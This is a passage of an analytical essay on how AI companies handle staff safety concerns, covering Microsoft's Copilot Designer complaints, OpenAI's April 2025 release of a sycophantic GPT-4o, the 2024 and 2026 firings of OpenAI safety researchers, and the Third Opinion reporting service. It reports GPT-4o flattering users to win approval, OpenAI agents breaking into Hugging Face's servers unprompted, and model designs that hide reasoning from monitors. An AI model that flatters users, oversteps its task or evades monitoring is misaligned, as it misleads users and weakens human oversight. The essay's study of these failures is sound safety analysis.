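The split also made each company's assurance less useful. OpenAI's finding that the technique did not bypass "our safety systems" did not cover the filters on a Microsoft product. Microsoft said the technique had failed against the filters in all its own image tools. But both findings concerned the bypass that Jones reported in December. Neither addressed his later complaint that Copilot Designer added sexualised women to pictures of car accidents, which requires no bypass.

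Microsoft says that one of its senior product leaders also shared Jones's feedback with OpenAI. It did not say when, or whether the feedback included his open letter. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board at the time, so it had a better way to raise the concern than the public website it referred Jones to. When a concern needs to go to a supplier, the company should pass it on itself, keep its own case open until the supplier answers, and then check that any fix works in its own product.

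### What Microsoft said about its channels

In January Microsoft said it had "established robust internal reporting channels to properly investigate and remediate any issues" and had recommended that Jones use them so it could validate and test his concerns before he took them public. It called employee feedback a critical part of its culture and said it was contacting him about any remaining concerns. In March, O'Brien reported, the company again said it had recommended these channels and said it appreciated Jones's effort in testing its technology.

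Jones had used one of the channels on the first day, and the security team had closed his case because the problem did not affect the network or accounts it monitored. He also reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He says that its email address reached five employees, that people who wrote to it got no tracking number, and that he knew of no deadline for a reply. He also says a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If that is true, the people who could fix a problem might never have heard about it. Jones did eventually meet with senior managers responsible for the product, so Microsoft listened to him more than its first reply would suggest.

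OpenAI said that it investigated Jones's report immediately, but he had no way of knowing this until the company made a statement to GeekWire, 52 days after he submitted the report. People who report a concern and get no answer cannot tell whether anyone investigated it or even read it, and may go public with a concern that someone has already resolved. If OpenAI had written to Jones within a few days to say that his technique did not work, he could have either shown that it did or dropped that part of his claim before posting his open letter. In such a reply, a company need only explain what it tested, what it found and how to dispute the result. Some whistleblower laws now set deadlines for giving feedback.

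In March Jones asked the board committee for three independent inquiries. The first would examine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the letter. The second would examine management's decisions to keep marketing AI products without disclosing known risks to consumers, including children. The third would review how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents and trains its staff to respond to them. The inquiries needed to be independent because the managers and lawyers he was complaining about would otherwise be judging their own conduct. He did not ask for an independent count of the harmful pictures, which would have helped the directors judge how serious the undisclosed risks were. Microsoft's published reply did not address his request, and the FTC confirmed only that it had received his letter.

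### The changes after the press coverage

By 8 March, two days after the letters became public, Copilot Designer was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried them and got a message that something may have triggered Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines. The tool also blocked requests for images of children playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder (2024), which cites CNBC. In a statement that Neowin quotes, Microsoft said it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place".

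Jones had described the "pro choice" and assault-rifle problems in his internal post 23 days earlier. Microsoft may already have been working on them, but it acted within two days of the press coverage, which suggests that the coverage prompted the changes when his internal reports had not.

The changes were also narrow. The Decoder reported that the tool could still produce violent car crash scenes and Disney characters. Blocking "pro choice" prevents the alarming pictures, but it also blocks requests for an ordinary poster and leaves the model unchanged. It also stops anyone from reproducing the result with the original prompt, so a company should save its test results before it changes a filter. Microsoft added a warning that users who repeatedly violated its guidelines could lose access to the tool. Without an exemption for testers, this could discourage other employees from running a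 bad prompt a hundred times to measure how often the tool fails.

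## How OpenAI weighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though the people making the decision knew that some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. They went ahead because the other results looked good, and OpenAI began withdrawing the new version within days.

The problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains the release decision in much more detail. It is unusually candid about the mistake, but it is still the company's own account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*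 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds employees' recollections, which differ from OpenAI's account on one important point.

### What OpenAI checked before the release

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Only a test of the combined model could have caught this, and OpenAI did test it in several ways.

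| Check | What it covered | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough, OpenAI later said |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Not designed to |
| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it | No, and flattery could improve the result |
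| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to use | Slightly off | Yes, but without measuring how much |

The user trial was an A/B test, in which the company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

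Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH because they found it too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

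Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. The difference matters because a company can test for a specific complaint like "this flatters people", but must first find out what a tester means by "this feels off". A verbatim record of each tester's remarks would have shown which kind OpenAI had received.

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" (quoted in Fortune). Some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's views or manner, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

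OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the good results could not answer the doubt

OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and trial results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". People who see the choice as a long list of measurements against a few testers' feelings will usually go with the measurements. But like LaMDA's claims to have feelings, many of these results would have been much the same whether or not the concern was right. A model's maths score, for example, doesn't measure whether it flatters people.

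The user trial was even less reassuring. Suppose that, after hearing from the testers, OpenAI thought there was a 30% chance that HH was seriously sycophantic. Suppose also that a sycophantic version would win a user trial 80% of the time, because people enjoy praise, and an otherwise similar version without the flattery would win 60% of the time. A win for HH would then raise the chance that it was sycophantic to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%. These numbers are invented, but a win raises the estimate whenever flattery makes winning more likely. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

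It was also unclear whether users coming back more often was a good sign. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to treat more use as a sign that a model is good for people, although the study does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

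OpenAI was entitled to count the trial results as a benefit of the update, and it could even have decided that a more popular model was worth a little more flattery. But to make that judgement it needed to know roughly how much flattery there was, and nobody had measured it. The decision-makers gave the testers' doubts some weight, but they let results that measured other things outweigh them, and nobody examined the concern itself.

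### How to turn the doubt into a test

The first step would have been to ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them and the replies they would have preferred. A complaint like "It validates people with over-the-top language" is already specific enough to test. An evaluator could write 200 messages in which users present weak plans or poor work and ask for an opinion. After the release, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT about a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential".

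The evaluator would then run each message on both the current model and the candidate, shuffle the replies, and have graders mark unearned praise without knowing which version wrote it. If each reply took two minutes to grade, two graders could get through all 400 replies in a working day. If the current model gave unearned praise 20% of the time and the candidate 40%, the 95% range for the increase would be roughly 11 to 29 percentage points. The testers noticed the flattery while chatting with the model, so it was probably common enough to show up in a test of a few hundred messages.

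Graders may disagree about how much praise an idea deserves. One test in *Syco-bench*, a small public benchmark, avoids this problem by checking whether a model favours an idea more when it is attributed to the user than to someone else. The idea's quality doesn't matter because the test measures only the difference. The other tests measure whether the model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, and plays along with delusional statements. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) linked to the benchmark on 4 May, nine days after OpenAI finished the rollout. Later that month, VentureBeat reported on another benchmark, from researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Those researchers may have begun work before the episode, but OpenAI could have done so too, and it could test the model before anyone else used it.

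One test may not be enough, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. Scores on the four parts of Syco-bench are only weakly related. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models, from before their assistant training to their final release. Every model deferred to false claims in the user's prompt, even before that training. Before assistant training, the models largely did not drop correct answers when the user objected, but every version after it did. A company that tested only for the first behaviour could miss a large increase in the second.

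*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a similar difference in existing tests run at successive stages of training. Models' tendency to accept a user's framing of a question was high throughout and changed little for most models, while their tendency to validate the user rose sharply. If OpenAI had measured only acceptance of framing, it might have concluded that HH was no worse than its predecessor. The evaluator should therefore measure what the tester described, and show the tester the prompts before anyone runs them.

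OpenAI also needed a standard that did not depend on its previous model. The rollback returned users to a late-March version known as GG. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company kept GG to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. A test that only compared HH with GG could have shown a small increase in sycophancy and made HH look acceptable, even though both versions flattered people too much.

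Even a well-designed test can miss a real problem. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, said the company should have had sycophancy tests but also asked what they would have shown. If a test finds nothing and the testers still think something is wrong, the evaluator should ask them for more examples before calling the concern unsupported.

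### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality could now block a launch, and it committed to blocking on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. Under this policy the testers' remarks could have stopped HH, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object or who would decide.

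There is good evidence that OpenAI expanded its testing. For an October 2025 update, it created new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and said the update cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though weaker at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation.

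By 2026 OpenAI could also estimate how often a new model would misbehave with ordinary users. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write a new final reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI used this to look for disallowed content and deception, but the same method could measure flattery. The company calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Replacing only the last reply would also miss flattery that builds up over many exchanges.

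It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions can now stop a launch, because a company has little reason to announce an update it decided not to release. OpenAI still had a reason to favour models that people return to. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

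In August 2026, OpenAI again decided to release a model after one of its checks had raised a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI launched the model anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

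This reasoning was better than in April 2025 because the trial measured the behaviour in question. But conversations about self-harm are uncommon, so a trial needs many users to detect a change, and OpenAI gave no numbers with its statement. It also launched before it could explain why the two results differed, and promised to investigate afterwards. The document's table of contents includes tests for emotional reliance but none for sycophancy, although OpenAI may run some that it does not publish.

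### When a vague remark deserves a test

Testers often feel that something is wrong with a model, and a company that held back a model each time would release nothing. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, is sympathetic to OpenAI on this point. He argues that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to say what is off about one, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them favourable, and he finds it somewhat impressive that such failures are not more frequent.

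This is a strong argument against giving every tester a veto, but a much weaker one against running a test. A one-day test can often run during the user trial without delaying the release. Even if it did cause a delay, a fairly small chance of a real problem could justify it. Suppose that releasing a sycophantic model would do 30 times as much harm as a two-day delay, and that a test would catch the problem 80% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the test is worth the delay if the chance that the tester is right exceeds 1 / (30 × 0.8), or about 4%.

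To use such a threshold, a company has to know how often its testers' vague remarks are right. It could find out by logging each remark before release and later checking what users experienced. If one remark in ten identifies a real problem, every remark is worth testing. If only one in a hundred does, the company could first ask the tester for an example and wait to see whether a second tester independently notices the same thing.

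Other evidence can make a tester's remark worth investigating. At OpenAI, more than one tester had doubts, the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The engineers had also just begun rewarding the model for pleasing users, so they had a specific reason to expect more flattery. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. Spending a day grading 400 replies would have been a small effort for a product that 500 million people used each week.

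## OpenAI staff fired after contact with outside researchers

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. He had shown some of his ideas to people outside the company, whereas the testers who doubted GPT-4o kept their remarks inside it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating another suspected leak. All four deny passing on confidential information. OpenAI has not published its evidence in either case, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

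### Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document

Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. It was unclear at the time what either man had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said that in 2023 he spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called "totally normal" at OpenAI. Before sending it, he checked for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but the outsiders could not open them.

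OpenAI called this a leak. When Aschenbrenner pressed the company to say which part was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* makes the same point.

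The line may not have meant the same thing as OpenAI's announcement that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years. A reader could infer from the announcement that the company thought very powerful AI might arrive by then, but not that it was planning on that date. If the line described OpenAI's plans, the three researchers learned slightly more from it than they could have from public statements, but if it was Aschenbrenner's own suggestion, they learned almost nothing about the company. Anyone with the document could probably find out quickly which it was. He had shared it as a Google Doc from his work account, so OpenAI could also find out what he had sent and to whom.

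The other grounds he described are harder to judge. He said OpenAI accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not remember at first who had received the document, which was more than six months old by then. It also objected that he had told outside researchers, including one at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because it had already warned him once. The earlier warning was for sending board members a memo that criticised the company's security.

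OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". The Star's reprint of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), does not quote her on the document. Aschenbrenner may have been freer to talk than other former staff. He said he had turned down close to $1 million in equity because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it.

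### The search for a leak about model designs

The 2026 case grew out of a disagreement over reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Researchers can read this "chain of thought" to check what a model is doing. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve it, and Wang was a co-author. But by summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

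Most of what is known about what happened next comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

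Greenblatt soon had an official role as well. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR conduct a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the inquiry, said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the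 three had set their messages in those chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. News outlets had reported the dismissals by 1 October.

The accusation could refer to telling Greenblatt something he was not authorised to know or to giving a story to the press. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. The three researchers deny being the source of the article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but not of talking to reporters.

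It is also unclear what information OpenAI was worried about. The Wall Street Journal said the suspected leak was about the internal designs of models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which sounds more like its computing systems than model design.

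### What OpenAI told the researchers and the public

OpenAI gave the three employees different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, reports that Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property.

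Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outside contact. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it never did. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and didn't share the contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not explain what Wang had done wrong.

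All three say they received no written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled.

On 8 October they posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to a passage the Associated Press quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let staff keep talking openly with outside safety researchers.

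OpenAI replied the next morning, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

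The company gave no details of the further breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is a fair reason for not telling the public, but it doesn't explain why the researchers have nothing in writing. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and is sympathetic to the researchers there, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was. He also accepted that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little. A written explanation could repeat the secret OpenAI was trying to protect, or become evidence in a lawsuit.

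On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI about the three researchers, calling them "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but such a letter does not compel a reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

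None of the three appears to have sued. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

### Where the accounts agree and differ

| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they work with outside safety researchers? | Yes, with executives' knowledge | Yes, as many of its researchers do | Agreed |
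| Did some use disappearing Signal messages? | Yes, as ordinary security practice | Yes, and it had not approved Signal | Agreed, but they dispute how much it matters |
| Did Wang have access to an executive's email? | Yes, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake | Yes, and the access itself was not the problem | Agreed, but what she did wrong is unknown |
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | They never shared any outside the company | Yes, more than once | Disputed |
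| Were the rules clear? | No, staff have to guess where the lines are | Yes | Disputed |
| Did their safety advocacy lead to the dismissals? | Yes, the stated reasons were a pretext | No | Disputed |
| What information was involved, and who received it? | OpenAI never told them | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Who was The Information's source? | Not them | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The two sides' statements about sensitive information could both be literally true. For example, if OpenAI had authorised Korbak to discuss a log file with Greenblatt, and he did so on Signal, he might have broken a rule on handling information without sharing anything Greenblatt was not allowed to know. OpenAI's term "mishandling" could also refer to something much worse.

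The claim that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext is even harder to check. The researchers had been outspoken. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. But Korbak had also written that he was very happy to be allowed to say this, and OpenAI had trusted him to deal with an outside investigator.

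People who worry most about safety are also likely to know the most people at outside safety organisations, so any search for a leak to such an organisation will tend to lead to them. OpenAI would have fired people like these three if it was punishing critics, but it could easily have suspected the same people in an honest search for a leak, so their outspokenness is weak evidence of its motive. A comparison with less outspoken staff who had made similar mistakes with sensitive information would be better evidence, but only OpenAI could make it.

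Whatever happened, these researchers specialized in monitoring AI models and talked to Greenblatt as a colleague in the same field, so they did not need an outsider to explain the problem to them. An engineer who needs a virologist's help to judge a model's answer would face the same rules on leaks, and probably has no board member to ask for permission.

### Why OpenAI guards its model designs

The idea behind a model's design may fit in a text message, whereas stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would mean copying enormous files from a guarded system. A competitor who learns the idea could skip months of failed experiments, and the company that ran them cannot make the competitor forget it.

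In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum, according to The Star. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Some employees feared that China could also break in. Aschenbrenner shared this fear and warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

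In July 2024, the same article found little evidence that AI at the time was a significant national security risk. That finding looks dated now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers without anyone asking them to.

A leak about a less monitorable design could also worsen the problem that concerned the researchers, because competitors who learn that the design works may copy it. Pachocki himself worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. But outside experts cannot say much about whether a design would defeat monitoring unless they know roughly how it works, so the information they need most may be what the company most wants to protect. Even Anthropic, which promised METR's staff "employee-like access" in September, told its employees not to share model architectures with them.

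Balesni's answer was to discuss the general principle and leave out the details. This can work well, but even a general question can reveal confidential information. If an OpenAI researcher suddenly asks what happens when a model writes down half as many steps, a well-informed outsider may guess why. However, people at several companies were already discussing such designs that summer, so an outsider who knew about the idea could have heard it elsewhere. To trace a leak, investigators need a detail that few people knew, such as the internal name of a technique or a wrong number that appeared in only one document.

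The risk also adds up with each consultation. Suppose staff consult outsiders 100 times a year, and each consultation has a 1% chance of accidentally revealing a secret. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A company that cares about its secrets therefore cannot rely on employees' judgement alone, even if everyone is careful and honest.

### What disappearing messages can prove

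Aschenbrenner and OpenAI could argue about a particular sentence because his document still existed. Once Signal messages disappear, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained a secret. People who use an informal channel therefore risk losing the evidence that could clear them, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Korbak said that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. They protect against someone who steals or hacks a phone, which a company worried about foreign spies should value. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Signal "wasn't approved" but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She did not say whether the company had prohibited Signal or had simply never approved it.

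Using disappearing messages is weaker evidence of leaking if many innocent people also use them. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a particular employee leaked, and that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent staff with outside contacts also use them, finding that the employee does raises the chance of guilt to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. If only 10% of those innocent staff use them, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could have estimated the real share of users by surveying its researchers anonymously. OpenAI may also have had other evidence, and it may have treated using Signal as an offence in itself.

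A breach of confidentiality is also weaker evidence of serious misconduct when it turns up in a general search of one person's files than when investigators find it by tracing a leak. Investigators who search years of anyone's messages for a breach will probably find something they can call one. In 2026 OpenAI was looking for the source of a particular leak. Aschenbrenner said that his 2024 interview began with a lawyer asking about his views on AGI and his loyalty to the company, and that investigators found the document when they went through his files.

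Asking to see an employee's personal phone has drawbacks beyond the case at hand. The phone may hold messages to a lawyer, a doctor, or a colleague with a concern of their own. Employees who expect such a request may stop consulting outsiders, or take more care to hide it. A company could reduce these problems by having an independent examiner search only for messages with named people between certain dates, and report only those that concern the suspected leak.

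### How uncertainty keeps people from asking

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is plausible, but he is in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured how the dismissals affected staff. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The company could check whether staff have become more reluctant by comparing the number of requests for outside contact before and after the dismissals, and by asking staff anonymously whether they had decided against making a request.

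Even a small risk of being fired can strongly deter an employee from talking to an outside expert. Suppose an employee has $1 million in equity that depends on keeping the job, and thinks there is a 2% chance of being fired for the conversation. The expected loss is $20,000, before counting salary or career damage. The employee bears this loss, while most of the benefit of catching a safety problem goes to the company and the public. Many reasonable people would keep quiet, especially if they were unsure whether the concern was right. Unclear limits on outside contact also do little to stop someone who has already decided to leak.

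OpenAI has assured staff that they can still raise concerns and work with outsiders. Mowshowitz argues that this assurance is weak evidence, since OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it. Staff would learn more from seeing a colleague who harshly criticizes the company consult outsiders openly and keep their job.

### What written rules would have to settle

The three researchers asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI says it already has "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It could support this claim by publishing the parts of those policies on outside contact, with their dates, without revealing anything about the three. Outsiders could then judge whether a careful employee would have known that the alleged conduct broke the rules.

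Greenblatt's changing roles show why a list of approved organisations would not be enough. He wrote a proposal that OpenAI staff were reading, commented on Balesni's draft as a colleague, and then worked on the Hugging Face inquiry as METR's contractor. Permission to discuss the draft with him would not obviously cover the logs, or the reverse. An approval should therefore name the person, the subject, the kinds of information staff may share and the date it expires. It should cover documents as well as conversation.

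The company would have to divide information into what staff may discuss freely, what needs approval and what they may never share, with examples from real work. A researcher could be allowed to ask how monitoring fails in general, but need approval to describe how an unreleased model behaves and be forbidden to explain its design. Borderline cases deserve the most attention. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI was partly about whether a statement is confidential when outsiders could have guessed most of it from public announcements, a question that a one-sentence rule could settle.

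A second reader should check anything in writing before it leaves the company. If the reader catches four out of five mistakes, the risk of an accident in each consultation falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one accident in 100 consultations falls from 63% to about 18%. The reader needs a deadline, perhaps two working days, because a slow approval can amount to a refusal. Once the reader has approved a document, the company should not punish the employee for a secret that both missed.

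Staff also need a channel that is secure, keeps a record and is easy for outsiders to use, or they will go back to Signal. The rules should cover what to do if an outsider still sends a Signal message, for example copying the exchange into the approved channel the same day. The requirement cannot cover every conversation, because the law protects some reports to government agencies.

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes would be more useful if the company defined them. Wang says she reported her mistake immediately. Staff need to know whether she was right to report it, if her account is complete, or what kind of conduct OpenAI punishes, if it is not. The rules should say that an employee who promptly reports an accident will not lose their job over that accident alone. Before dismissing anyone for a serious breach, the company should tell them in writing what information they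 are accused of sharing, when and with whom, and give them a chance to reply. It can let them read the most sensitive details in a secure room without keeping a copy. New limits should apply only from the day staff receive them, since the researchers' main defence is that they followed the norms of the time.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work, and these included some written limits on outside contact. Apollo Research's agreement requires assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo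 can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

These terms make clear what Apollo's assessors may do, but not whether an OpenAI engineer can safely ask a professor a question. They are also little help to an employee concerned about the company's own conduct, because OpenAI would learn about the conversation before it properly began.

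## Asking outside experts anonymously through Third Opinion

Since December 2024, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has offered to put questions to outside experts for people who cannot safely ask themselves, through a free service called Third Opinion. The service is for people who work on advanced AI, have seen something that worries them, and want an expert's view before deciding whether it is a real concern.

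AIWI, then named OAISIS, argued in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) that employees need the service because asking friends, approaching an expert directly or speaking publicly can be unsafe and may still not tell them whether their worry is justified. Karl Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI developed Third Opinion with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024.

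AIWI accepts questions about the development or use of advanced AI models if the underlying concern is not yet public, the employer may be acting against the public interest, and the employee is worried about contacting experts directly. The concern can be as small as a company not following up on its testers' findings. Lawyers and journalists can also use the service to check technical claims.

### From question to answer

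AIWI's user guide, *Third Opinion*, describes the process. The employee first writes a question that contains nothing confidential and nothing that points to her or her employer. She submits it through a form reachable only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. AIWI tells people never to use a work computer and suggests a public network they don't regularly use, such as a café's. It stores no email addresses, so it cannot notify her of a reply. Instead, she gets login details and has to check back every day or two.

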